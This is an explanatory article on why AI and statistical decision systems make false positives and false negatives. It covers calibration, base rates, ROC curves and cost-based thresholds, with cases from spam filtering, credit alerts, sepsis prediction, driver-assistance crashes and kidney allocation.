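# Why AI systems that act under uncertainty make harmful false positives and false negatives

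## What false positives and false negatives are, and how they harm people

A system makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it treats something absent as present, and a false negative, or miss, when it treats something present as absent. AI systems make both errors because they can rarely observe directly the fact that matters, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour or whether the shape ahead on a motorway is a parked car. They compute an estimate from evidence, and people decide in advance what happens when that estimate is high enough.

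The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are older than AI. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, used them for mass X-ray screening for tuberculosis, and argued that because no two cases are exactly alike, a diagnosis is always somewhat uncertain and is better thought of as a probability. The same is true when an email filter classifies a message as spam.

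### The four outcomes of a spam filter

Suppose an office receives 1,000 emails in a week, and 200 of them are spam (all the numbers here are invented). Each message is either spam or legitimate, and the filter either moves it to the junk folder or delivers it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Really spam | Really genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter moves it to junk** | 180 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 188 |
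| **Filter delivers it** | 20 (false negatives) | 792 (true negatives) | 812 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which what the system is meant to detect is present, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of these cases that the system flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that the system does not flag, here 792 of 800, or 99%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged, here 180 of 188, or about 96%.

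Sensitivity and specificity come from the columns of the table, and PPV comes from its top row. These measures are easy to confuse. This filter junks 1% of genuine emails, and about 4% of the emails in the junk folder are genuine, so a claim about its "false alarm rate" could mean either figure. The difference matters when a system moves to a new setting, because PPV changes with the base rate. Sensitivity and specificity generally stay the same for a given test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains.

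The results in the table depend on the filter's threshold. The filter gives every email a score for how strongly its wording, sender and links point to spam, and acts on emails that score at or above the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80. A score need not be a probability, but if the developers present it as one, it should be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of 20 emails scored at 70%, about 14 should turn out to be spam. Those 14 fall below the threshold, so they would make up most of the filter's 20 misses. Nushi, Amershi and colleagues point out in *How to build effective human-AI interaction* that many standard machine-learning methods, including neural networks, do not produce calibrated scores without further work.

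The filter handles 972 of the 1,000 emails correctly, so its makers could advertise 97% accuracy, but that figure treats every mistake as equal. An error cost is the harm that one false positive or false negative does to a stated party. If a piece of spam in the inbox wastes a minute of the reader's time and a lost genuine email wastes an hour, the 20 misses waste 20 minutes and the 8 false positives waste eight hours. In much of medicine, false negatives are worse, since leaving a dangerous disease untreated can do far more damage than treating a healthy patient. According to Nushi and colleagues, developers mostly train models as though all mistakes were equally harmful, because they often do not know the real error costs, which may also differ between customers.

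Abstention means that a system makes no decision and instead waits, asks or passes the case to a person. For example, a spam filter could put doubtful emails in a folder marked "unsure". Whether this helps depends on how carefully someone checks the folder. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, as when an office worker empties the junk folder although a client's name is visible in it.

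Totals can make such a system look better than it is. Yerushalmy observed that when health officials want only the number of sick people in a population, false positives partly make up for false negatives. The invented filter junked 188 emails when 200 were spam, so its count was only 6% too low, but it put 28 messages in the wrong place. When the purpose is to pick out individuals, the errors no longer cancel, because letting one guilty person go free does nothing for someone else who was wrongly accused.

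Filling in the table also requires knowing the truth about each case. In Yerushalmy's study, five specialists read chest films of the same 1,256 people, and the number they called positive ranged from 50 to 100. When one of them reread the films two or three months later, he had missed 22% of the ones he now called positive the first time. Yerushalmy called the difficulty a vicious circle, because measuring how well a test finds sick people requires already knowing who is sick, and only tests can show that. He therefore counted a film as positive when at least three of the five readers called it positive, which makes the standard more consistent, though it can still be wrong.

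### Estimating, deciding and acting

There are three steps between the evidence and the harm. The system makes an estimate (this email scores 93), a rule turns the estimate into a decision (93 is above 80, so treat it as spam), and the system acts on the email. The same wrong estimate and decision can have quite different consequences, depending on whether the filter attaches a warning label, moves the email to a folder, or permanently deletes it.

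A wrong estimate harms nobody until something acts on it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered nearly this same claim in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an add-on that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, and any match put an alert on the person's credit report. Thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list. One of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car in California in February 2011, and the salesman refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez later canceled a trip to Mexico.

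He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried an alert. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors during the seven months at issue. The alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's files. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the first group had suffered a concrete harm. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared an alert that nobody outside the company saw to an insulting letter kept in its writer's desk drawer.

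The ruling settles only who may sue for damages in federal court, a narrower question than who is worse off. The plaintiffs argued that many of the 6,332 reports had probably gone out in other months, and the majority called that a serious argument but rejected it for lack of proof. The majority also left open whether a person who knows about such an alert, and worries, has suffered a harm. The distinction is still useful, because the same kind of mistake was made about all 8,185 people, but in Ramirez's case, unlike most, a business had asked for the report and then acted on it.

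For false negatives, "acting" has to include not acting. When a car's software fails to detect an obstacle, it causes harm by not braking.

### From a misfiled email to a death

In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), a mostly Microsoft-based team, wrote in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that automated systems typically draw inferences under uncertainty and so often produce false positives and false negatives, with behaviour that can be "disruptive, confusing, offensive, and even dangerous". Donald Norman in 1994 and Kristina Höök in 2000 had already recommended verification steps or limits on autonomy for intelligent software, and Eric Horvitz had proposed in 1999 that a system weigh benefits and drawbacks before acting on a guess. Besides the 18 design guidelines for which the paper is known, Amershi and colleagues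 explained why ordinary good design does not solve the problem. Designers of conventional software aim for consistency and try to prevent errors, but an AI product may respond differently after an overnight update or a change in lighting that its user would never notice, and its errors are too common to prevent reliably.

Some false positives do little harm. For example, a spam filter puts an invitation in the junk folder, and the recipient finds it two days later and apologises for the late reply.

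A false positive does more harm when it locks someone out of an account. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes people who lost their accounts, along with personal and business data, after Meta's automated moderation wrongly accused them of breaking rules on child sexual exploitation. Some feared a visit from the police. Meta acknowledged some errors but denied that the problem was widespread, so the "thousands" in the title is disputed. Platforms also face pressure to avoid false negatives. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* notes that authorities have pushed large technology firms to make their platforms safer, and that Meta reported removing 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children.

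When a diagnosis is missed, the AI system involved may only have made a suggestion to a doctor. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. When the advice was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The product was a sham and no patient was at risk, so the figures cannot be applied to a working clinic, but they make it plausible that a wrong suggestion could lead a competent doctor to miss a cancer.

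The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two night-time crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In both crashes, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a Ford with its hands-free system engaged drove at more than 70 mph into a stationary car in its lane. Neither the driver nor the system braked. Three people in the stationary cars died. The software's miss was not the only cause. The system requires the driver to watch the road, and the NTSB found that one driver was distracted by the car's display, while the other was speeding, impaired, and probably using a phone. It also found that both drivers relied too much on the automation, and that Ford's collision-avoidance systems probably could not have stopped for a stationary car at such speeds in the dark.

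### What makes an error severe

The type of system doesn't reliably predict how much harm its errors will do. A spam filter apparently caused the Florida law firm Odom & Barlow to miss a client's deadline to appeal a court order. The order required the client to pay its opponent's legal fees, which could reach $1 million according to the ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*. It arrived by email, and the firm's server apparently classified it as spam. The firm had set the server to delete spam permanently without notifying anyone. The Law for Lawyers Today reports that the other side's lawyers got in touch only after 30 days, when the time to appeal had run out. The trial judge refused to reissue the order, and the Florida District Court of Appeal upheld the refusal. In *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017), the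 appeal court replaced its first opinion with a new one but denied the client a rehearing.

The filter made the same estimation error here as with the late invitation, but the harm differed in size and in whether anyone could undo it. The size depended on what the message contained, not on how confident the filter was. People can recover a message from a junk folder but not after permanent deletion, and here the appeal deadline also prevented correction. Wrongly banned Instagram users fall somewhere in between, because Meta reinstates those whose appeals succeed and permanently bans those whose appeals fail.

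How quickly an error causes harm determines how long people have to intervene. The law firm had 30 days. In the Philadelphia crash, the hands-free system's recorder first showed the stopped car as the vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was less than 50 feet away. No appeal or human check can help in so little time, so any protection has to be in place beforehand.

An error that somebody could easily reverse does the same damage as an irreversible one if nobody detects it. Thirty days would have been enough if anyone at the firm had known that an order was missing. Ramirez learned of his alert at the dealership, called TransUnion the next day and eventually got it removed, but the 6,332 others offered no evidence that they knew of theirs.

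### Who chooses the system and who bears its errors

The severity of an error also depends on whose loss is counted. The deploying organisation puts the system to use and usually sets its threshold, the user works with the output, and the affected person bears the consequence. One person can fill all three roles, such as someone who sets up a spam filter for their own mailbox. On Instagram, Meta deploys the moderation system, and an account holder who loses a business page is both a user of the product and the person affected.

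In the TransUnion case, TransUnion ran the name check, car dealers used it, and customers like Ramirez lived with the result. The two errors had very unequal consequences for a dealer. A false negative could lead to an unlawful sale, since American law generally forbids business with anyone on the list, while a false positive meant at worst a lost customer. Ramirez's dealer still made the sale, because his wife bought the car. A dealer considering only its own interests would have had little reason to object to a product that produced many false positives. In the two Ford crashes, the harm fell even more clearly on people who weren't using the system. Both drivers who had the hands-free system switched on escaped with minor injuries, and all three people who died were in other cars.

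Design advice tends to focus on users. Amershi and colleagues limited their guidelines to AI features that people use directly, and they acknowledged that a product could follow the guidelines on social norms and bias and still seriously damage someone's life or livelihood. People affected by a system they never use can't adjust its settings or report a mistake through its interface.

Even someone who pays for a service may be in this position. Odom & Barlow's IT consultant had advised the firm against automatically deleting suspected spam and had recommended an online backup costing $700 to $1,200 a year. The firm declined both suggestions, which saved it that expense, but its client, a public utility, lost the right to appeal.

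## Where the uncertainty in an AI system's judgement comes from

An estimate can be wrong because the evidence is ambiguous, because the system learned to predict the wrong thing, because it is now handling cases unlike those it learned from, or because its score does not mean what people take it to mean. More data or a better model removes some of these errors, but not all.

### The same evidence can fit different truths

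Suppose 100 hospital patients have identical records, including age, temperature and blood results, but 30 of them have sepsis and the other 70 do not. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. A system that works only from the records cannot tell the two groups apart. If it flags all the patients, it makes 70 false positives, and if it flags none, it makes 30 false negatives. Even the best software using only these records would make at least 30 errors on average.

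A new blood test could lower that floor. If 25 of the 40 patients who test positive have sepsis, and 5 of the 60 who test negative do, then flagging only the positives leaves 15 false positives and 5 false negatives, or 20 errors instead of 30. A million more records without the test would only help to establish that 30% is the right estimate for this kind of patient, which would leave the floor at 30 errors.

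Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and learning more cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that somebody could find out. Uncertainty about how a coin will land is aleatoric, while uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic and shrinks with more tosses. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. Before the blood test existed, for example, the difference between the 30 patients and the 70 would have looked like chance.

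*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) avoids that difficulty by splitting a system's average squared error into two parts that depend only on the evidence and the estimate. Irreducible error is the spread of true outcomes among people whose data are identical. Learning error is the squared gap between the system's estimate and their true average outcome. For the 100 patients, counting sepsis as 1 and no sepsis as 0, the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A system that puts their risk at 50% instead of 30% adds a learning error of 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.25. Data on more patients or better software can remove the 0.04. The 0.21 is irreducible only with the evidence already used, and new kinds of information about each patient could lower it, because it results from unrecorded facts as well as pure chance.

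The remaining error seems to be very large for predictions about the course of someone's life. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that drew on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken job training. The organisers released the answers for half of the families and used the rest for scoring.

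The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them by R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. For each outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so the choice of technique mattered little. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families that had experienced the event. An agency that used such predictions to find families about to lose their homes would miss many of them unless it also flagged a great many families who were in no danger.

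To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades the best entry had badly misjudged. One girl's father had died unexpectedly after the last round of data collection, and her mother had become depressed. A boy at an online school had spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games, and the survey happened to cover that term. His average was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. Another girl had said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it did not show how violent the relationship was. Better questions might have helped in her case, but no survey at age 9 could have recorded the death of the first girl's father, which happened later.

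The effect of more data therefore depends on whether it comes from more families or from more questions per family. Data on more families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because every extra question multiplies the combinations of answers that a model has to learn about. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived.

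The six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For height, complex methods barely improved on predictions from just the child's sex and height at age 9.

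Another possible explanation is that a few thousand families are too few to train an accurate model. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a competition in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use government registers covering about 6 million people. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were correct. Adding training cases beyond about 100,000 barely improved it. A model built on a survey of 1,382 people with known outcomes identified 66%, and 91% of its positive predictions were correct, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

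Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible performance by simulating a population in which age, partnership and intentions were fully known, leaving only conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception to chance. The highest possible F1 score for the survey, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The best model scored 0.76. Better data or methods might close part of that gap, and newer models may already be able to, since the competition ran in 2024. The true ceiling may also be higher than estimated, because some of what the simulation treats as chance may have causes that biologists could measure. However, that would require data, such as records of events inside cells, that nobody is likely to collect for a whole population.

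Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions over very short periods, such as a day, or where an outcome's earlier value is a good guide to its later one. Their findings therefore apply most directly to systems that predict people's outcomes years ahead, for example in child protection, and much less to a hospital alarm that predicts a few hours ahead.

### Learning a stand-in for the truth

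Developers train a model on cases with recorded answers, but those answers may be only a stand-in for the truth. The model then learns to predict the stand-in. This happened with the first Epic Sepsis Model, which the US medical-records software company Epic Systems released in 2018 to warn hospital staff of patients at risk of sepsis.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers identified sepsis cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. They also dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, said that it predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". Clinicians miss some cases, and a model built this way treats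 those patients as not having sepsis. Singh said that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients. He did not accuse Epic of an error in its own analysis.

The model's inputs made the problem worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that antibiotics were among the model's predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises after the order.

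*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a test of a sepsis prediction model on about 77,000 hospitalised adults. The researchers compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not, one pair at a time, and measured how often the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score. Guessing would achieve 50%. The model was right 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis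 had begun.

Training on more of the same records would not have fixed this, because the model would have learned to reproduce more exactly what clinicians noticed and when. Changing what the model is trained to predict does help. Epic released a second version in 2022, built around a research definition called Sepsis-3, which looks for organ failure alongside a suspected infection. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the second model's accuracy on the same pairwise measure fell only slightly, from a range of 82% to 92% across four health systems to a range of 80% to 90%.

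The new target is still a proxy for sepsis. Researchers infer a suspected infection from a culture and antibiotics in the patient's record, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. The number of cases also depends on the definition used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, a definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881, and one based on Medicare's rules for quality reporting gave 2,366. The same alert can be a true positive under one definition and a false positive under another, and no algorithm can settle which definition is right. Yerushalmy had the same difficulty with chest films in 1947.

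### The same score can mean something else in a new place

The two prediction competitions were easier than real use in that teams trained and tested their models on outcomes from the same years and population. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes that machine learning works best when the past resembles the future. A hospital that buys a model applies it to later patients, who often come from a different region and have different illnesses.

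The first Epic model's results varied widely between evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83% on the pairwise measure. Dutta and colleagues cite a figure of 47% from a test that counted only predictions before treatment, and one of 83% from a test that used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis. Much of the range may therefore reflect different ways of testing rather than differences between hospitals.

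Wong and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used one definition and one method for 227,091 visits at four American health systems. For each health system, they calculated the threshold on the model's 0-to-100 scale that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
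|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 5.9% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 7.1% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 3.7% | 72% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 2.2% | 60% |

If Michigan and Emory swapped thresholds, the software and its estimate for each patient would stay the same, but each hospital's errors would change. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because fewer patients reach 37 than 14. It would also have fewer false alarms, which staff might take as a sign that the system was working well. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would catch more than 60% of its cases but would also flag more patients who did not have sepsis.

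All four sites had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on. This may partly explain why the thresholds differ, since a score of 14 in Michigan and a score of 37 in Atlanta come from models with the same name but different internal settings. The patients also differ, and Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, which is often more complicated. Hospital routines matter too, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that gap, compared with 10% at Emory.

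The right threshold can also vary within one organisation. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity across all visits, but 18 was best for patients admitted through the emergency department.

More data helps here if it comes from the hospital that will use the model. A hospital can use its own recent records to find the score that catches 60% of its cases, and Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to check the model's performance this way. Michigan could not learn what a score of 14 means for its own patients from a larger national dataset.

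### Poorly calibrated scores

Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the second Epic model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even when they set the threshold very high, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate of 2.9%.

Poor calibration is a different fault from poor ranking. If a model gave 80% to every patient whose true risk was 40%, and 40% to every patient whose true risk was 20%, it would rank the patients correctly but double every risk. A doctor who used the scores only to decide whom to treat first would still choose the right patients, but one who treated everybody above 50% would wrongly include the patients whose true risk was 40%.

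AI models that answer yes-or-no questions with a probability, instead of writing text, are well calibrated on some tasks and poorly calibrated on others. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) reports tests of several such models on six datasets, with questions such as whether a message was harmful or whether a document was relevant to a search. For one model, Jev, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 3 percentage points on a set of harmful and harmless prompts and 29 points on a set of scientific papers, though it still ranked 92% of pairs correctly on the papers. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had gaps of between 10 and 34 points. These models give probabilities as numbers for software to read, so the results may not hold for a chatbot that writes "I'm fairly sure".

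Further training on examples from the tasks had mixed effects. When Messoudi and Mansar trained a small model on about 10,000 such examples, its calibration gap fell from 23 points to 2 on a test for malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, but rose from 5 points to 16 on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" is therefore of little use unless it names the task and the data behind it. In practice, an organisation cannot assume that the model's stated probabilities are accurate. In roughly half of the settings tested, simple ways of choosing a threshold, including trusting those probabilities, led to more misses among the cases the system let through than the chosen limit allowed.

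### Equally good models that disagree about a person

Models with about the same overall accuracy can give different answers about the same individual, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In the Dutch births competition, the best register model missed 36% of the people who went on to have a child, but only 21% were missed by all five of the top models. So for at least 15% of the people who had a child, the winning model was wrong and at least one of the other top models was right. Part of this disagreement may come from the teams' thresholds, because a model that flags more people will catch some that a stricter one misses.

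Models do not always disagree this much about what matters. The entries in the Fragile Families Challenge resembled one another closely, and most of their errors were about the same families. Where models do disagree, accuracy can decide between them only if one is clearly better, and in the Dutch competition very different methods scored almost the same. A language model trained on life histories had an F1 score of 0.57, against 0.59 for the winner. Averaging models would at least stop a person's result from depending on one team's choices, but when Sivak and colleagues tried it with the top models, the combined predictions were no more accurate. Nobody was going to act on the competition's forecasts of who would have a baby, but if a welfare office used such a model to choose whom to investigate, some people would come under suspicion only because of which supplier's software the office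 had bought.

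## How a decision threshold trades one error for the other

A welfare agency has to decide how high a score must be before it accuses someone of fraud, whichever supplier's software it buys. Suppose the software scores 1,000 benefit claims from 0 to 100, and 200 of the claims are fraudulent (all the numbers for this agency are invented). Fraudulent claims mostly score high and honest ones low, but their scores overlap.

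| Score | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 70 | 10 | 88% |
| 60–79 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 40–59 | 40 | 110 | 27% |
| 20–39 | 20 | 240 | 8% |
| 0–19 | 10 | 400 | 2% |

If the agency accuses everyone who scores 60 or more, it catches 130 frauds, misses 70 and accuses 50 honest people. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches 40 more frauds but accuses 110 more honest people. Raising it to 80 spares 40 of the original 50 honest people but misses 60 more frauds. The agency cannot separate the frauds from the honest claims within a band, because the score is all it has to tell them apart. Narrower bands would not help as long as each still contained both kinds of claim.

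To reduce both errors, the agency has to separate the scores of honest and fraudulent claims more clearly. Suppose it starts comparing claims with employers' payroll records, which lowers the scores of many honest claims and raises the scores of many fraudulent ones. With the threshold still at 60, it might miss 30 frauds instead of 70 and accuse 24 honest people instead of 50. A better model using the old records could also help, but only by removing learning error.

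### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-offs at every threshold in one graph. The vertical axis is sensitivity, here the share of frauds the agency catches. The horizontal axis is 1 minus specificity, the share of honest claims it flags. With the original records, a threshold of 80 catches 35% of frauds and flags about 1% of honest claims. Lowering the threshold raises both figures, to 65% and 6% at 60, 85% and 20% at 40, and 95% and 50% at 20.

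The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches another 30% of the frauds and flags another 5% of honest claims, while lowering it from 40 to 20 catches only another 10% of the frauds and flags another 30% of honest claims. Changing the threshold moves the agency along the curve, while better evidence moves the curve up and to the left. With payroll records, the agency could catch 85% of frauds while flagging 3% of honest claims instead of 20%.

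A model that guessed at random would produce a straight diagonal line. The area under the curve is the pairwise measure of ranking that researchers used for the sepsis models, and it is about 89% for the agency's original records. The area helps compare models, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. To choose a threshold, the agency has to decide how bad each error is.

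### The threshold that minimises cost

Machine-learning researchers usually credit the rule for choosing a threshold to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Let p be the calibrated probability that the thing sought is present, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting costs no more than not acting when

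(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.

Collecting the terms in p gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the system should act when

**p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms use this threshold implicitly. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold can be far lower. A bank may therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

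Only the ratio of the two costs matters, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. The agency therefore doesn't need to put a sum of money on either error, but it does need to measure both from the same starting point, which Elkan warns is easy to get wrong. For example, an agency might count 10 units as a loss when it misses a fraud and the same 10 units as a gain when it catches one. That doubles the apparent importance of catching fraud and makes the threshold too low.

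Where a method ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired threshold.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. Organ agencies normally offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they look for someone who will accept it. They can abandon the order for a kidney that seems hard to place, but then they pass over patients with higher priority.

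The researchers trained models to estimate the probability that a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, so a "positive" is a kidney that is easy to place. A false positive keeps a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence, where it may go to waste. A false negative takes an easy-to-place kidney out of the sequence and needlessly passes over patients. The researchers weighted the first error at 1 and the second at 0.5, which puts the threshold at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would leave the normal sequence, even though someone near the top of the list would probably have taken it.

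In a test on past records, the most accurate model identified 3,300 of 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys of reasonable quality and needlessly rerouted 1,870 of 13,612 easy ones. A model that used only the standard index of donor quality, with the same weights on the two errors, identified 485 fewer of the hard-to-place kidneys and needlessly rerouted 1,111 more of the easy ones. Richer evidence reduced both errors, as the payroll records did in the invented example. But the weight of 0.5 on passing over a patient is the researchers' assumption. Someone who considered that as bad as risking a wasted kidney would set the threshold at 50%, and fewer kidneys would leave the sequence.

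### Whose costs count

Suppose the welfare agency loses 10 units when it misses a fraud and 1 unit in staff time when it makes a false accusation. Its threshold is 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. But a false accusation also does 50 units of harm to the accused person through lost benefits, legal help and worry. If the agency counts that harm, a false positive totals 51 units, and the threshold rises to 51 / (51 + 10) = 51/61, or about 84%.

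Both calculations use the same software, claims and formula. In the table of scores, a threshold of 9% means accusing everyone who scores 40 or more, because 27% of the claims in the 40–59 band are fraudulent, compared with only 8% in the band below. A threshold of 84% means accusing only those who score 80 or more.

| Score threshold | Frauds missed | Honest people accused | Cost to the agency | Cost to the accused |
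|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 130 | 10 | 1,310 | 500 |
| 60 | 70 | 50 | 750 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 30 | 160 | 460 | 8,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 400 | 500 | 20,000 |

The agency's cost is lowest at a threshold of 40, where it accuses 160 honest people. Its calculation leaves out a cost of 8,000 that falls on others, so it can choose this threshold without any arithmetic error or ill will. The car dealers who bought TransUnion's name check could similarly ignore the trouble it caused their customers. A law that made the agency compensate people it wrongly accused would add some of that cost to its calculation.

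The higher threshold can also harm people. At 80 the agency misses 130 of the 200 frauds, and taxpayers or other claimants may have to pay for them. If the agency's figure of 10 leaves out some of that harm, it is too low, and the right threshold is below 84%. Counting everyone affected can therefore raise or lower the threshold.

Leaving out third parties matters less in other settings. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same costs of 10 and 1 for alerts about attacks on a computer network, and so gets the same threshold of 1/11. A false alarm there mainly wastes the time of a security analyst, who works for the organisation the alerts protect. The organisation bears most of the harm from both errors, so it has reason to weigh them properly.

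### Can errors be priced at all?

The rule assumes that one number can express how much worse one error is than the other. A developer of software that checks moles for melanoma, for example, could multiply the penalty for a missed cancer by some factor. But as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, this supposes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, which some ethicists reject. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the matter, because it requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" without setting a figure, and leaves developers to justify the measures they choose.

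A defender of the rule can reply that an agency weighs the two errors against each other whenever it picks a threshold, even if it refuses to state the weights. For a calibrated probability, a threshold t minimises expected harm if a false positive is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. An agency that accuses people of fraud at 80% is acting as though a false accusation were four times as bad as a missed fraud, and one that accuses at 50% is acting as though they were equally bad. If the ratio looks indefensible, the threshold probably is too.

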